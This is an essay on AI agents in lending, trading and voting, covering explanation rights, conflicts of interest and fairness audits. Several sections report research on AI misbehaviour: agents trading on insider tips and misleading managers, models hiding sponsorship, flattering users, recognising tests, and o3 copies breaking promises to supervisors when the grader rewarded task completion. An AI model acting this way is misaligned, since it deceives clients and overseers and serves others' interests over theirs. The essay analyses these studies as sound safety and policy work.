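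Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want are difficult or impossible to extract. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg think a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* (2025), a notice from their research group, MINT.

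This approach is useful to a regulator, who can learn more by comparing a lender's predictions with the outcomes of 100,000 loans than by reading 100,000 written explanations. The evidence is still incomplete, because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Trading is harder to test. If an agent beat the market by 2 percentage points in an average year, and its results typically varied by 10 points from year to year, it would take about 100 years of results to tell its skill from luck by the usual statistical standard. Markets also change, partly because other traders adapt, whereas the human body that aspirin acts on is much the same as it was a century ago. For many shareholder votes, people don't agree on what a correct decision would be.

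Of the people affected, the refused borrower benefits least from a model's accuracy. If the model is right 95% of the time, she still doesn't know whether her case is in the other 5%. A more accurate diagnosis normally helps the patient, but a more accurate credit model mainly helps the lender avoid losses, and may help it refuse the borrower. A trading agent's client is in a position closer to the patient's, and could reasonably prefer a good test record to a good explanation if a convincing record existed.

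### What a client can agree to

A patient can give informed consent to taking lithium without knowing how it works, and a client can give informed consent to using an opaque agent in the same way. But the client needs to understand what the agent may do without asking, how much it could lose in a bad week, how well it has performed at this particular task, who earns money from its trades, and how to stop it. The client should also know that if the agent loses a large amount, there may be no way to find out what went wrong.

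A loss cap arguably makes most of this explanation unnecessary. Someone who puts $500 in a separate account, can't lose more than that and can afford to lose it all has understood what matters most. The argument seems right for a sum like this, since people buy lottery tickets on the same basis.

With larger sums, a cap gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose a client has $10,000 in one company's shares and tells the agent to sell if the account falls to $9,000. Bad news arrives overnight, the shares open 30% lower, and the agent sells for $7,000. The client agreed to risk $1,000 and has lost $3,000. Even when a cap works, it limits only the size of a loss, so an agent could stay within it while trading on an insider tip or favouring products that pay the broker. If the supplier replaces the model in August, a client who agreed in May is relying on test results for a different system.

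A client's agreement to limits is therefore enough for ordinary losses on money the client can spare, provided the limits hold. It is not enough for retirement savings, and it doesn't excuse disloyalty or lawbreaking. Votes have no equivalent of a loss cap, because a fund can't cast a vote that is only 10% wrong. The closest substitute is a written voting policy that lists the questions the system must leave to a person.

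Clients can accept the risks of an opaque model only for themselves. A bank that agrees to use one has not obtained the borrower's agreement, and if she must tick a consent box to apply for any loan, her tick is poor evidence that she agrees. Similarly, a DAO member can authorise an AI delegate to vote with her 500 tokens, but she can't waive the objections of another member who holds 200 and loses the vote.

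That other member did agree, by joining, to accept the results of token votes, and human members don't normally have to justify how they vote, so it would be odd to demand a full account of the AI delegate's reasoning. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that members should be able to find out that an AI agent cast the votes, whose tokens it used and what instructions it had. Whether such a vote is legitimate is a separate question.

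### What EU and US law require

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes without human involvement if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. But someone who has consented can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

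The Court of Justice of the EU decided what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her credit standing as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", but the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

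An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that the woman the company had scored should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and other people's scores over a year so that she could check the result. The Court of Justice held that the company must instead explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because she couldn't readily understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

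Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company that makes this claim must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The regulator can therefore examine material that the borrower never receives.

A lender that uses a large language model could have difficulty meeting the "actually applied" standard, because a fluent explanation written by the model would not meet it if the explanation were unfaithful. The court said that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining, but it did not consider what should happen if no faithful explanation is available. The lender's safest course would probably be the one Rudin recommends, using a model that people can read.

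Lenders often buy scores from another company, but that company may still have the duty to explain. In the earlier SCHUFA case, the court treated the scoring itself as an automated decision, according to *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary by the Swiss legal centre CDBF.

The GDPR offers less to the other people affected. A brokerage client could argue that an agent's trade is a decision with legal effects on them, but the Austrian ruling doesn't settle that. A client who approves each order also isn't subject to a solely automated decision. An outvoted token holder will usually have no claim, because the vote is about a proposal, not the holder. The rules may also change. In October, the Council of the EU announced member states' negotiating position on simplifying data protection law (*Digital rulebook*, 2026).

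In the United States, lenders must give consumers the "principal reasons" for refusing credit, as Vredenburgh notes. This duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision. Under the federal rule, Regulation B, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But the official commentary on the rule has long allowed a lender to name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough. The duty is specific to credit and doesn't cover brokerage clients or shareholders.

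### One refusal explained in two ways

Imagine that Ana applies for a $12,000 car loan and the lender's model turns her down. The lender could write:

> Our advanced AI system assessed your application using more than 400 factors, including your income, debts and payment history, and gave each an appropriate weight. Unfortunately, you did not meet our criteria.

All of this may be true, but Ana can do nothing with it. She doesn't know which factor to check or change, and the letter would read the same if the lender had confused her with somebody else. A better letter would be:

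> We lend when our model estimates a chance of default below 8%. It estimated yours at 11%, mainly because you missed a store-card payment in March and owe $9,000 on cards with a total limit of $10,000. We count card debt because people near their limits have less room for an unexpected bill. Without the missed payment, the estimate would have been 7%. With card debt of $4,000, it would have been 7.5%. We would have approved the loan in either case. If the payment record is wrong, you can send us proof and a member of staff will review the decision.

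Ana closed her store card in January, so she can see that the March record is probably a mistake. If it turns out to be correct, she can pay off some of her card debt before applying again. She can also object to the 8% cut-off now that she knows about it. An American notice that listed only "missed payments" and "card balances" would be more informative than the vaguer of the two letters but less informative than the more detailed one. She might check her records after reading it, but she wouldn't learn that the March payment alone had made the difference.

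The second letter is useful only if it is true, so the lender must have rerun the model without the missed payment and with the lower debt. Even a true letter doesn't guarantee that Ana's next application will be approved, because the lender may have changed the model or the cut-off by then.

A supervisor would learn little from either letter. To judge the lender, the supervisor would need access to the model and its test results, and a count of the applicants who challenged a refusal and turned out to be right.

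## Whose interests does the system serve?

Suppose a broker's AI agent puts $20,000 of a client's money into a fund that charges 0.9% a year, when an almost identical fund charges 0.1%. The agent may have rated the more expensive fund as worth the extra $160 a year. But the broker may earn a commission on it, or the fund may have appeared more often in the model's training data. The client can't tell from the trade why the agent chose the fund, and the agent's own explanation may not reflect how it made the choice. A human adviser who chose the fund to earn a secret commission would breach the duty of loyalty.

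### How a conflict gets into an agent

A model can favour some investments without anyone intending it, because its training text mentions some companies far more than others. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) warns of a feedback loop in which recommendations bring a dominant company more investment and therefore more visibility, so models recommend it even more. The bias can also work against the firm that uses the model. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) gives the example of an institution that wants to invest in energy but gets advice tilted towards technology.

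The developer may also profit from what the model recommends. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026). In a survey for *AI Financial Advice* (2026), fewer than 3% of people named a particular investment when they wrote a request for financial advice, yet the models' answers sometimes recommended branded products. That doesn't show that anyone paid for the mentions, but a mention that reaches millions of savers is worth money, and a developer could start charging for it.

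The company that deploys the agent has its own sources of income. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) says that robo-advisers often favour funds run by their own parent company. It also criticises Robinhood's reliance on payments from the trading firms that execute its customers' orders. A broker paid this way earns more from an agent that trades ten times a day than from one that trades once a month, so it has little reason to fix an agent that trades too much. Votes can raise the same problem. JPMorgan does banking business with many of the companies whose shares its asset managers vote, so a vote against a chief executive's pay could annoy a customer.

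The easiest way to steer an agent deliberately is through the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before the customer's message and that the customer normally never sees. In *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo* (Woods, 2026), Lo warns that a brokerage could tell its model to favour products that generate commissions. The instruction would take one sentence and would reach every customer's agent the same day.

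### When the goal is only roughly what the client wants

An agent can also fail a client when nobody is trying to profit. Imagine that Ruth has $100,000 and needs $90,000 of it in a year's time to buy a flat. She tells an agent to maximise her return. It can buy a government bond that pays 4%, or take a speculative position with a 60% chance of gaining 50% and a 40% chance of losing 50%. The expected return on the speculative position is

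$$0.6\times 50\% + 0.4\times(-50\%) = 10\%$$

which beats 4%, so the agent takes the bet. In four cases out of ten, Ruth is left with $50,000 and can't buy the flat. She would have refused the bet if anyone had described it to her.

Economists often represent a cautious person's preferences by the logarithm of their wealth, so that halving it hurts as much as doubling it helps. For someone with those preferences, the bet is worth the same as a certain sum *C*, where

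$$\ln C = 0.6\ln(150{,}000)+0.4\ln(50{,}000)$$

This gives about $96,700, so even leaving the money in cash would be better.

Repeating the bet makes things worse. If the agent stakes the whole account ten times in a row, the average result is about $259,000, which would look good in an advertisement, but a few long winning streaks account for most of that average. With six wins and four losses, Ruth has about $71,200. Overall, she has a 62% chance of finishing with less than she started with.

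Adding a limit only partly helps. If Ruth allows at most a 5% chance of falling below $90,000, the agent could still pick an investment with a 4% chance of losing everything. A sensible plan would put $90,000 in the bond and take risks only with the rest, but the agent can't come up with that plan unless it knows about the flat. A competent human adviser would have asked. Failing to ask is mainly a breach of the duty of care, but it also involves the duty of loyalty if the broker left out the question because a bond that Ruth holds for a year generates hardly any trades.

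Training can introduce another goal that nobody wanted. Developers train models partly by having an automated grader score their output, and a model may learn to aim for a high score instead of the behaviour the score is meant to measure. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained some copies of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and other copies on documents in which these preferences were reversed.

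The researchers then gave the copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Copies of a late version broke it 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if they had learned that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So further training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The experiment involved no financial advice, and models on sale have had safety training. But if a developer trained a trading agent on customers' ratings, it could learn to produce reports that customers rate highly, whether or not it was looking after their money.

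### Do models favour whoever pays?

In the most direct test so far, *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with a system prompt that encouraged them to favour certain airlines but didn't require it. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at little more than half the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and picked the sponsors at random so that a model's bias toward a particular airline couldn't explain the results.

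Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Most models recommended it more often when the customer seemed well off. Many also brought it up when the customer had already chosen an unsponsored flight. The researchers found no false statements about prices or flight times. But the models that mentioned the sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and Claude 4.5 Opus, which did well on most other measures, almost never disclosed it.

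Another of their tests is closer to financial advice. A customer in serious money trouble asked for help. The system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when this was necessary for the customer's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested them in at most 1% of trials, while every other model did so in at least 60%, even though the instruction gave them an obvious reason to refuse.

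Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten openly available models and two from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% among the open models and from 53% to zero among OpenAI's. A client could try the same defence when choosing funds. But it doesn't help someone who doesn't know there is anything to compare, and the researchers don't regard it as a remedy for harmful products. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials.

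All these models had an instruction from a company, so the experiments measure how easily a company can turn a model against its users, not how often brokers do so. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested. Still, the gap between Claude 4.5 Opus and the others on payday loans shows that a model can resist such an instruction.

### Flattery and deception

An agent can also let a client down by agreeing with them. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan et al., 2026) tested eight models on questions about companies' financial filings. The researchers work for Writer, which sells AI to businesses. GPT-5.2 stuck to its answers when the user simply disputed them. But when the researchers added invented details of the user's beliefs and past behaviour that pointed to a wrong answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 87% to 49%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 83%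 to 24%.

The models often did not mention the influence. GPT-5.2 did not acknowledge it in 76% of the answers it got wrong. When another model removed the biasing details beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose only to 67%. This is awkward for brokers because a good agent needs to remember that a client hates debt or likes technology shares. It should use those preferences to decide what to buy, but they shouldn't affect how it reads a company's accounts.

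Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn published the insider-tip experiment with GPT-4 in 2023. It is now mostly of historical interest, but *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the scenario with seven later models, all openly available and none at the frontier. Across a range of instructions and pressures, single agents traded on the tip in 35% of runs, and teams of three did so in 68%. Those that made the trade also misled the manager about it roughly nine times in ten.

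### The SEC's abandoned rule

In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American brokers and investment advisers, proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in "predictive data analytics". It covered almost any technology that a firm used with investors to predict, guide or direct their investment behaviour, from a machine-learning model to an app feature that prompted people to trade.

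Under the proposal, a firm would have had to check whether the technology took the firm's own interests into account, and test it before use and periodically afterwards. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. Suppose a broker's model ranked funds partly by the commission they paid. The broker could have eliminated the conflict by removing commissions from the model's inputs, or neutralised it by adjusting the ranking until commissions made no difference. Telling customers about the commissions would not have been enough. The firm would also have had to keep written policies and records. The proposal made no exception for models that the firm couldn't interpret.

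Industry critics objected that the definition was broad enough to cover an ordinary spreadsheet, and that firms would give up useful tools to avoid the cost of checking them. The complaint about breadth was fair. A rule limited to systems that recommend or place trades would have addressed most of that complaint, but the SEC never adopted a narrower version. In June 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew the proposal along with 13 others.

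Investment advisers are still fiduciaries, and brokers must still act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. These duties are harder to apply when a customer connects an outside agent to a brokerage account, because the broker may not have recommended anything and the model's developer may not be registered as an adviser. Even the 2023 proposal might not have covered this arrangement, since it dealt with technology used by brokers and advisers.

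### Stanford's proposal

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, would close that gap with a duty of loyalty. Their August policy brief, *Designing Loyalty*, argues that both the developer of the underlying model and the company that offers the agent to users should be fiduciaries, at least in sensitive fields such as finance and health. The software can't bear the duty because it has no legal personhood and no assets to pay a judgment. The duty would apply only when an agent acts with a user's delegated authority, and only to the delegated task.

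They list four obligations. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and keep it from steering users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm users' interests. Companies could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. For some high-stakes actions or fields, including financial services, they would need the user's consent before the agent acts.

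The effect of the consent requirement depends on how specific the consent must be. If a client must approve each trade, a broker could no longer offer an agent that trades while the client sleeps. If approving a standing instruction once is enough, brokers already comply. Genasci Smith and colleagues say they don't want a person to approve everything, but they don't specify which decisions need approval.

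Genasci Smith and colleagues also have requests for three public bodies:

| Body | Request |
|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Work with industry groups on digital credentials that identify the user, the company controlling the agent and what the agent may do. They should expire quickly, and the user should be able to revoke them at once. |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator | Run a registry of agents that meet NIST's standard, and receive reports of unauthorised actions, financial damage and serious departures from instructions. |
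| Congress | Create the limited fiduciary status by law, require the incident reports, make registration conditional on NIST's standard, and pass a privacy law that restricts agents to the data a task needs. |

The registry comes from the AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner put forward in June 2026. The draft would also bar agents from benefiting their providers in ways that harm the user. The credentials would be immediately useful to brokers, because agents now often log in with the user's own details, and the broker can't see that the user authorised the agent only to rebalance a portfolio, not to withdraw cash.

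Genasci Smith and colleagues don't think lawsuits by users would be enough, because users rarely notice disloyalty and each loses little. They also doubt that courts would impose a duty of loyalty without a new law. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, thinks the basis for that duty already exists, because a fiduciary relationship can arise from the facts when one party undertakes to act for another who reasonably relies on it. Lange argues that a developer undertakes to do this by designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user, and that someone who has used and personalised a general assistant for months is relying on it. The argument is more convincing as ethics than as a prediction about American courts, but it explains why a company could owe users loyalty even if its terms of service deny it.

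### Designing an agent to be loyal

A legal duty doesn't specify what an engineer should build. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out a procedure for designing and auditing fiduciary AI systems. The designer establishes the context in which the system will operate, identifies its principals and assesses their best interests, and only then makes the system loyal to those interests and suitably careful. In Ruth's case, the designer would find out about the flat before choosing a goal for the agent. With a pension fund's votes, even identifying the principals is hard, since the system might serve the fund's manager, the trustees or the teacher whose savings are at stake.

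According to Woods, Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, wants to teach a model about loyalty by training it on all US laws, regulations and court cases that involve financial ethics. Lo calls these "a fossil record" of attempts to exploit investors. He would add modules for empathy, humility and fairness, and release the model free to the public. He thinks it would be a bad mistake to let AI agents make independent investments until better systems exist.

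The legal record is a good source because it describes thousands of tricks in detail, along with the excuses that courts rejected. But a model can recognise misconduct and still commit it. In one of Onyame and colleagues' transcripts, a Llama model noted in its private reasoning that it had used insider information, then decided to tell its manager that the trade was based on market analysis. Lo's model would need training to act on what it knows, and then testing in situations where misconduct is rewarded. Court cases also come years after the events, so the record will contain little about tricks that only an AI agent could play.

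### Can anyone specify loyalty for a machine?

As Ruth's example suggests, nobody can write down a client's interests completely, and the law has never required human fiduciaries to do so. A trustee doesn't need a full theory of a child's welfare to know that secret commissions are forbidden. A company can likewise keep commissions out of an agent's inputs and instructions, and test for favouritism by changing which fund pays the commission while keeping everything else the same. If the recommendations shift to whichever fund pays the commission, the agent is disloyal, whatever reasons it gives. The company can run this test without understanding the model's internal workings.

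Telling the model to be loyal is less reliable. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to consider only the customer's interests, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time. Training looks more promising. After Onyame and colleagues trained their models on general examples of honesty unrelated to trading, the share of runs in which teams traded on the tip and kept up the deception under questioning fell from 62% to 15%. A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test, and Højmark and colleagues show examples of this, so a broker should also check its records of real trades for the same favouritism.

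Some companies object that opacity prevents them from ensuring that their agents act in good faith. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues that, if so, this is a reason not to deploy them. That seems right for retirement savings but too strict for money a client can spare, provided that the company has removed the conflicts of interest it knows about.

### Is disclosure enough?

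A more modest position is that agents may serve companies as long as users know it. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* treats this as an acceptable alternative to requiring agents to work for users. This position respects people's choices, and a client might reasonably accept an agent with a conflict of interest if it is free.

The best evidence on whether disclosure protects people comes from a study of book buying, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In the study, 2,012 regular ebook readers chose a book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", so a reader with no outside influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

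| What the readers used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

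The warning and labels lowered the persuasive chatbot's success by 5.7 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People may be more careful with their savings than with a free book, but they can judge a book's description more easily than a fund's prospects. A label is even less useful if the agent buys the fund before the client has seen it. Disclosure is therefore worth requiring, but it can't replace a ban on the conflicts of interest that do the most harm.

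### Human advisers have conflicts too

Comparing AI agents with an ideal adviser is unfair to the agents. Feng and colleagues describe bank staff who push high-commission deposits and brokers who trade excessively to earn fees. They cite a study of Canadian households in which clients' portfolios reflected the adviser's tastes more than the client's age or risk tolerance. The advised portfolios cost about 2.5% a year, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than comparable funds that adjust their risk as the investor ages. If $100,000 grows at 6% a year before costs, a client who pays 2.5% instead of 1% has about $66,000 less after 20 years.

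An agent that charges a flat fee and has no products to sell could easily be more loyal than such an adviser, and many people who could never afford a good human adviser could afford the agent. This is a strong argument for letting AI agents manage money, but not for exempting them from the duty of loyalty, which exists because human advisers gave in to the same temptations. A manager who wants a human sales force to push a bad fund has to persuade hundreds of people, some of whom will refuse or tell a regulator, but with an AI agent the manager only has to change a line in the system prompt.

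## Does the system treat people fairly?

An agent with no conflicts of interest can still serve some customers worse than others. It might suggest a more cautious portfolio to a woman than to a man with the same savings and plans, or a lender's model might refuse an applicant because of her neighbourhood. Unfairness also arises when every customer has an agent but some agents are better than others, since a good bargain for one person is often a bad one for someone else.

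### Changing only the name

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them pairs of job applications that are identical except for the name. If "Emily" gets more interviews than "Lakisha", the name must be the reason. The test is much easier to run on a language model, because researchers can submit the same mortgage application thousands of times and change only a name, a stated sex or an address. This kind of audit shows whether the model reacts to the change, but not whether its decisions are good, since a model that refused everybody would pass.

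The early results were bad. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025, first released in 2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 6,000 mortgage applications based on real ones. The model recommended approving Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants. Hispanic and older applicants also did worse. Telling the model to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap between Black and white applicants.

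GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, and recent audits have had mixed results. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small, openly available models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused. One version kept the applicant's actual neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian. The other moved the applicant to a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar average income. Three of the four models refused the first version significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused about 55% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34% of the same applications when they were moved to white ones. However, the applications stated the percentage of minority residents, which made the cue obvious.

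Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found almost no sign of bias. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, changing only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons by race and sex showed a difference that survived correction for the number of tests. When the audit was obvious and the models were asked an open question about the request's purpose, they called it a bias test 89% of the time. So the researchers also hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. The models then gave that answer only 2% of the time and still showed no detectable preference.

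This is good evidence that the newest models don't react much to names. The evidence is weaker for other cues, and the study used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision. The test in which models ranked borrowers side by side could also have missed a small penalty. Being listed first helped applicants about as much as names helped the most favoured group, so a lender that lists applicants alphabetically might favour those whose surnames come early in the alphabet.

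The two audits used different models and different cues, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results. A bank can't assume that it will get the better result. Cook and Kazinnik (2025) point out in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* that banks have reason to run open models on their own computers to keep customers' data private, and the more worrying audit tested models of that type. For human lenders, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) found in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that a gap of only 1 to 2 percentage points in refusals remained after they accounted for the risk factors they could observe, so a gap of 20 points would be far worse.

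### Advice for men and advice for women

Results on investment advice are more consistent, and the main difference is by sex. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a "Wo"*, asked 33 models from five companies the same questions, changing only "man" to "woman". On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less of their money into share funds. Extra information about the investor narrowed the gap without closing it.

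This small gap adds up over time. Suppose $100,000 grows at 6% a year for 30 years and shares return 4 percentage points a year more than bonds. A woman with 1.8 percentage points less of her money in shares would end up with about $11,600 less, or 2% of the final sum.

*AI Financial Advice* separates the effect of a user's stated identity from the effect of what they ask. When GPT-5.2 answered prompts written by 1,000 American adults, it recommended putting 1.5 percentage points less in diversified share funds for women's prompts labelled female than for men's prompts labelled male. About 1 point of this came from the content of the prompts, because men wrote more about shares and women more about debt and safe savings. The other half point came from adding "I am a woman" to an otherwise identical prompt. Labels for race made practically no difference, but developers train models to ignore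 statements like "I am Black", and a name or dialect might still have an effect.

When men and women get different advice because their prompts differ, the difference isn't obviously unfair, since a woman who asks about safe savings may want them. But she may be asking because nobody has explained share funds to her, and a good adviser would find out whether that was the reason.

In the same study, GPT-5.2 answered each prompt five times. Its recommended holding of shares typically varied by 6.5 percentage points from one answer to the next, about twelve times the effect of the female label. This random variation therefore affects any one customer far more than her sex does, but it roughly evens out over thousands of customers, while the label lowers women's holdings as a group.

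Researchers have tested other characteristics less. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) contains 31,734 answers from GPT-4o, now an old model, to invented Indian customers who differed in sex, age, caste, district and other details. These details substantially changed the figures in the advice and how the model framed it. None of these audits tested nationality.

Human advisers don't set a high standard of fairness. *Gender differences in financial advice* (Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues, 2025) studied the minutes of about 27,000 real meetings and found that advisers recommended costlier funds to women, even after accounting for risk. In the example above, a fund that charged 0.1 percentage points more a year would cost the woman more than the models' caution does.

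### Three measures that conflict

Changing one word can't settle what a lender should do when groups repay at different rates. Researchers who study this question mostly use three measures. Under *equal approval rates*, the lender approves the same share of each group. Under *equal error rates*, the model has the same false-positive rate (FPR) and the same false-negative rate (FNR) for each group. A "positive" here is a prediction of default, so the FPR is the share refused among people who would have repaid, and the FNR is the share approved among people who default. Under *equal predictive value*, the same share of the people refused in each group would have defaulted. That share is the positive predictive value (PPV).

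Each of these sounds like something a fair lender would do. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a lender generally can't do all of them at once. She was writing about tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but the arithmetic is the same. If *p* is the share of a group that would default, then

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

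Defaulters whom the model correctly refuses make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, the model also refuses (1 − PPV)/PPV people who would have repaid. Multiplying these two quantities and dividing by 1 − *p*, the share of the group that would repay, gives the false-positive rate.

Suppose that 10% of group A and 20% of group B would default, and that the model has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in both:

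| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Would default | 300 | 600 |
| Defaulters the model refuses | 210 | 420 |
| Repayers the model refuses | 140 | 280 |
| Share of refusals that are correct (PPV) | 60% | 60% |
| Share of repayers refused (FPR) | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Approval rate | 88.3% | 76.7% |

Refusals are equally likely to be correct in both groups, but people who would have repaid are more than twice as likely to be refused if they are in group B. The lender could try to lower group B's false-positive rate to 5.2% while still refusing 70% of its future defaulters. But then 77% of refusals in group B would be correct, compared with 60% in group A, so applicants in group A could complain that the lender refuses them on weaker evidence. The lender could instead approve both groups at group A's rate by refusing only 350 people in group B. Even if all 350 would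 have defaulted, it would still lend to 250 others who would default. That is 42% of group B's defaulters, compared with 30% in group A.

Better prediction reduces these gaps but rarely removes them. A model can have equal predictive value and equal error rates across groups if the groups default at the same rate, or if it never refuses anyone who would have repaid, but lenders can't count on either condition.

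### Choosing a measure for credit and for advice

The conflict occurs with real loans too. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett et al., 2025) examined 79,251 personal loans that a large American online lender made in 2019, using a conventional model that did not use race or sex. Loans to Black borrowers earned the lender 7.7% a year, while loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to women earned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. The researchers didn't have the lender's model, so they built their own from the same inputs. It underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women. Black borrowers were therefore paying slightly less than their risk warranted, and women slightly more.

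Adding race and sex to the model would correct both errors. It would cut the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points, while the approval rate for women would rise by 1.5 points. American law forbids lenders to do this. The ban protects Black applicants here, but it makes women pay more than men of the same risk.

Equal predictive value is probably the best main test for credit. People have a strong claim that a lender should judge them by how likely they are to repay, and approving a loan that someone can't repay doesn't help them. A serious objection arises if group B defaults more often because its members inherited less and have fewer relatives who can help in a bad month. Under equal predictive value, lenders will then refuse group B's reliable borrowers more often because of that history. Someone who thinks lenders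 should share this burden will prefer equal error rates. More data won't settle the disagreement, because it is about who should bear the harm from the model's mistakes.

Advice is different because the adviser isn't trying to protect itself from the client. Equal error rates suit it better, meaning that unsuitable recommendations, whether too cautious or too risky, should be equally common among women and men. Recommending the same average holding of shares to both groups, the equivalent of equal approval rates, would be a poor target because clients differ in age, debts and plans. Equal error rates also suit a system that votes for people, since it may predict some members' wishes more accurately than others'.

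A client can say how much risk she wants to take, and her sex is a poor substitute for her answer. Some people would still defend the half-point difference on the grounds that women are, on average, more cautious investors. But women also tend to live longer and so have to fund a longer retirement, which could justify a difference in the opposite direction.

### How proxies stay hidden

A lender that deletes race from its applications may still use it indirectly through a proxy, which is information that can stand in for race, such as a postcode. Cook and Kazinnik gave five open models from 2024 the finances of 197 simulated mortgage applicants and, instead of race, the university each had attended. On average, every model set a higher interest rate for graduates of Howard University, a historically Black institution, than for graduates of Brigham Young University, where less than 1% of students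 are Black. The gap ranged from 0.01 to 0.16 percentage points. On a $285,000 loan, which was typical in the study, a gap of 0.16 points adds about $456 a year in interest.

If a language model marks applicants down because of their university, the penalty can easily go unnoticed. Anyone could see it and object if the decision were made with a readable points system of the kind Rudin recommends.

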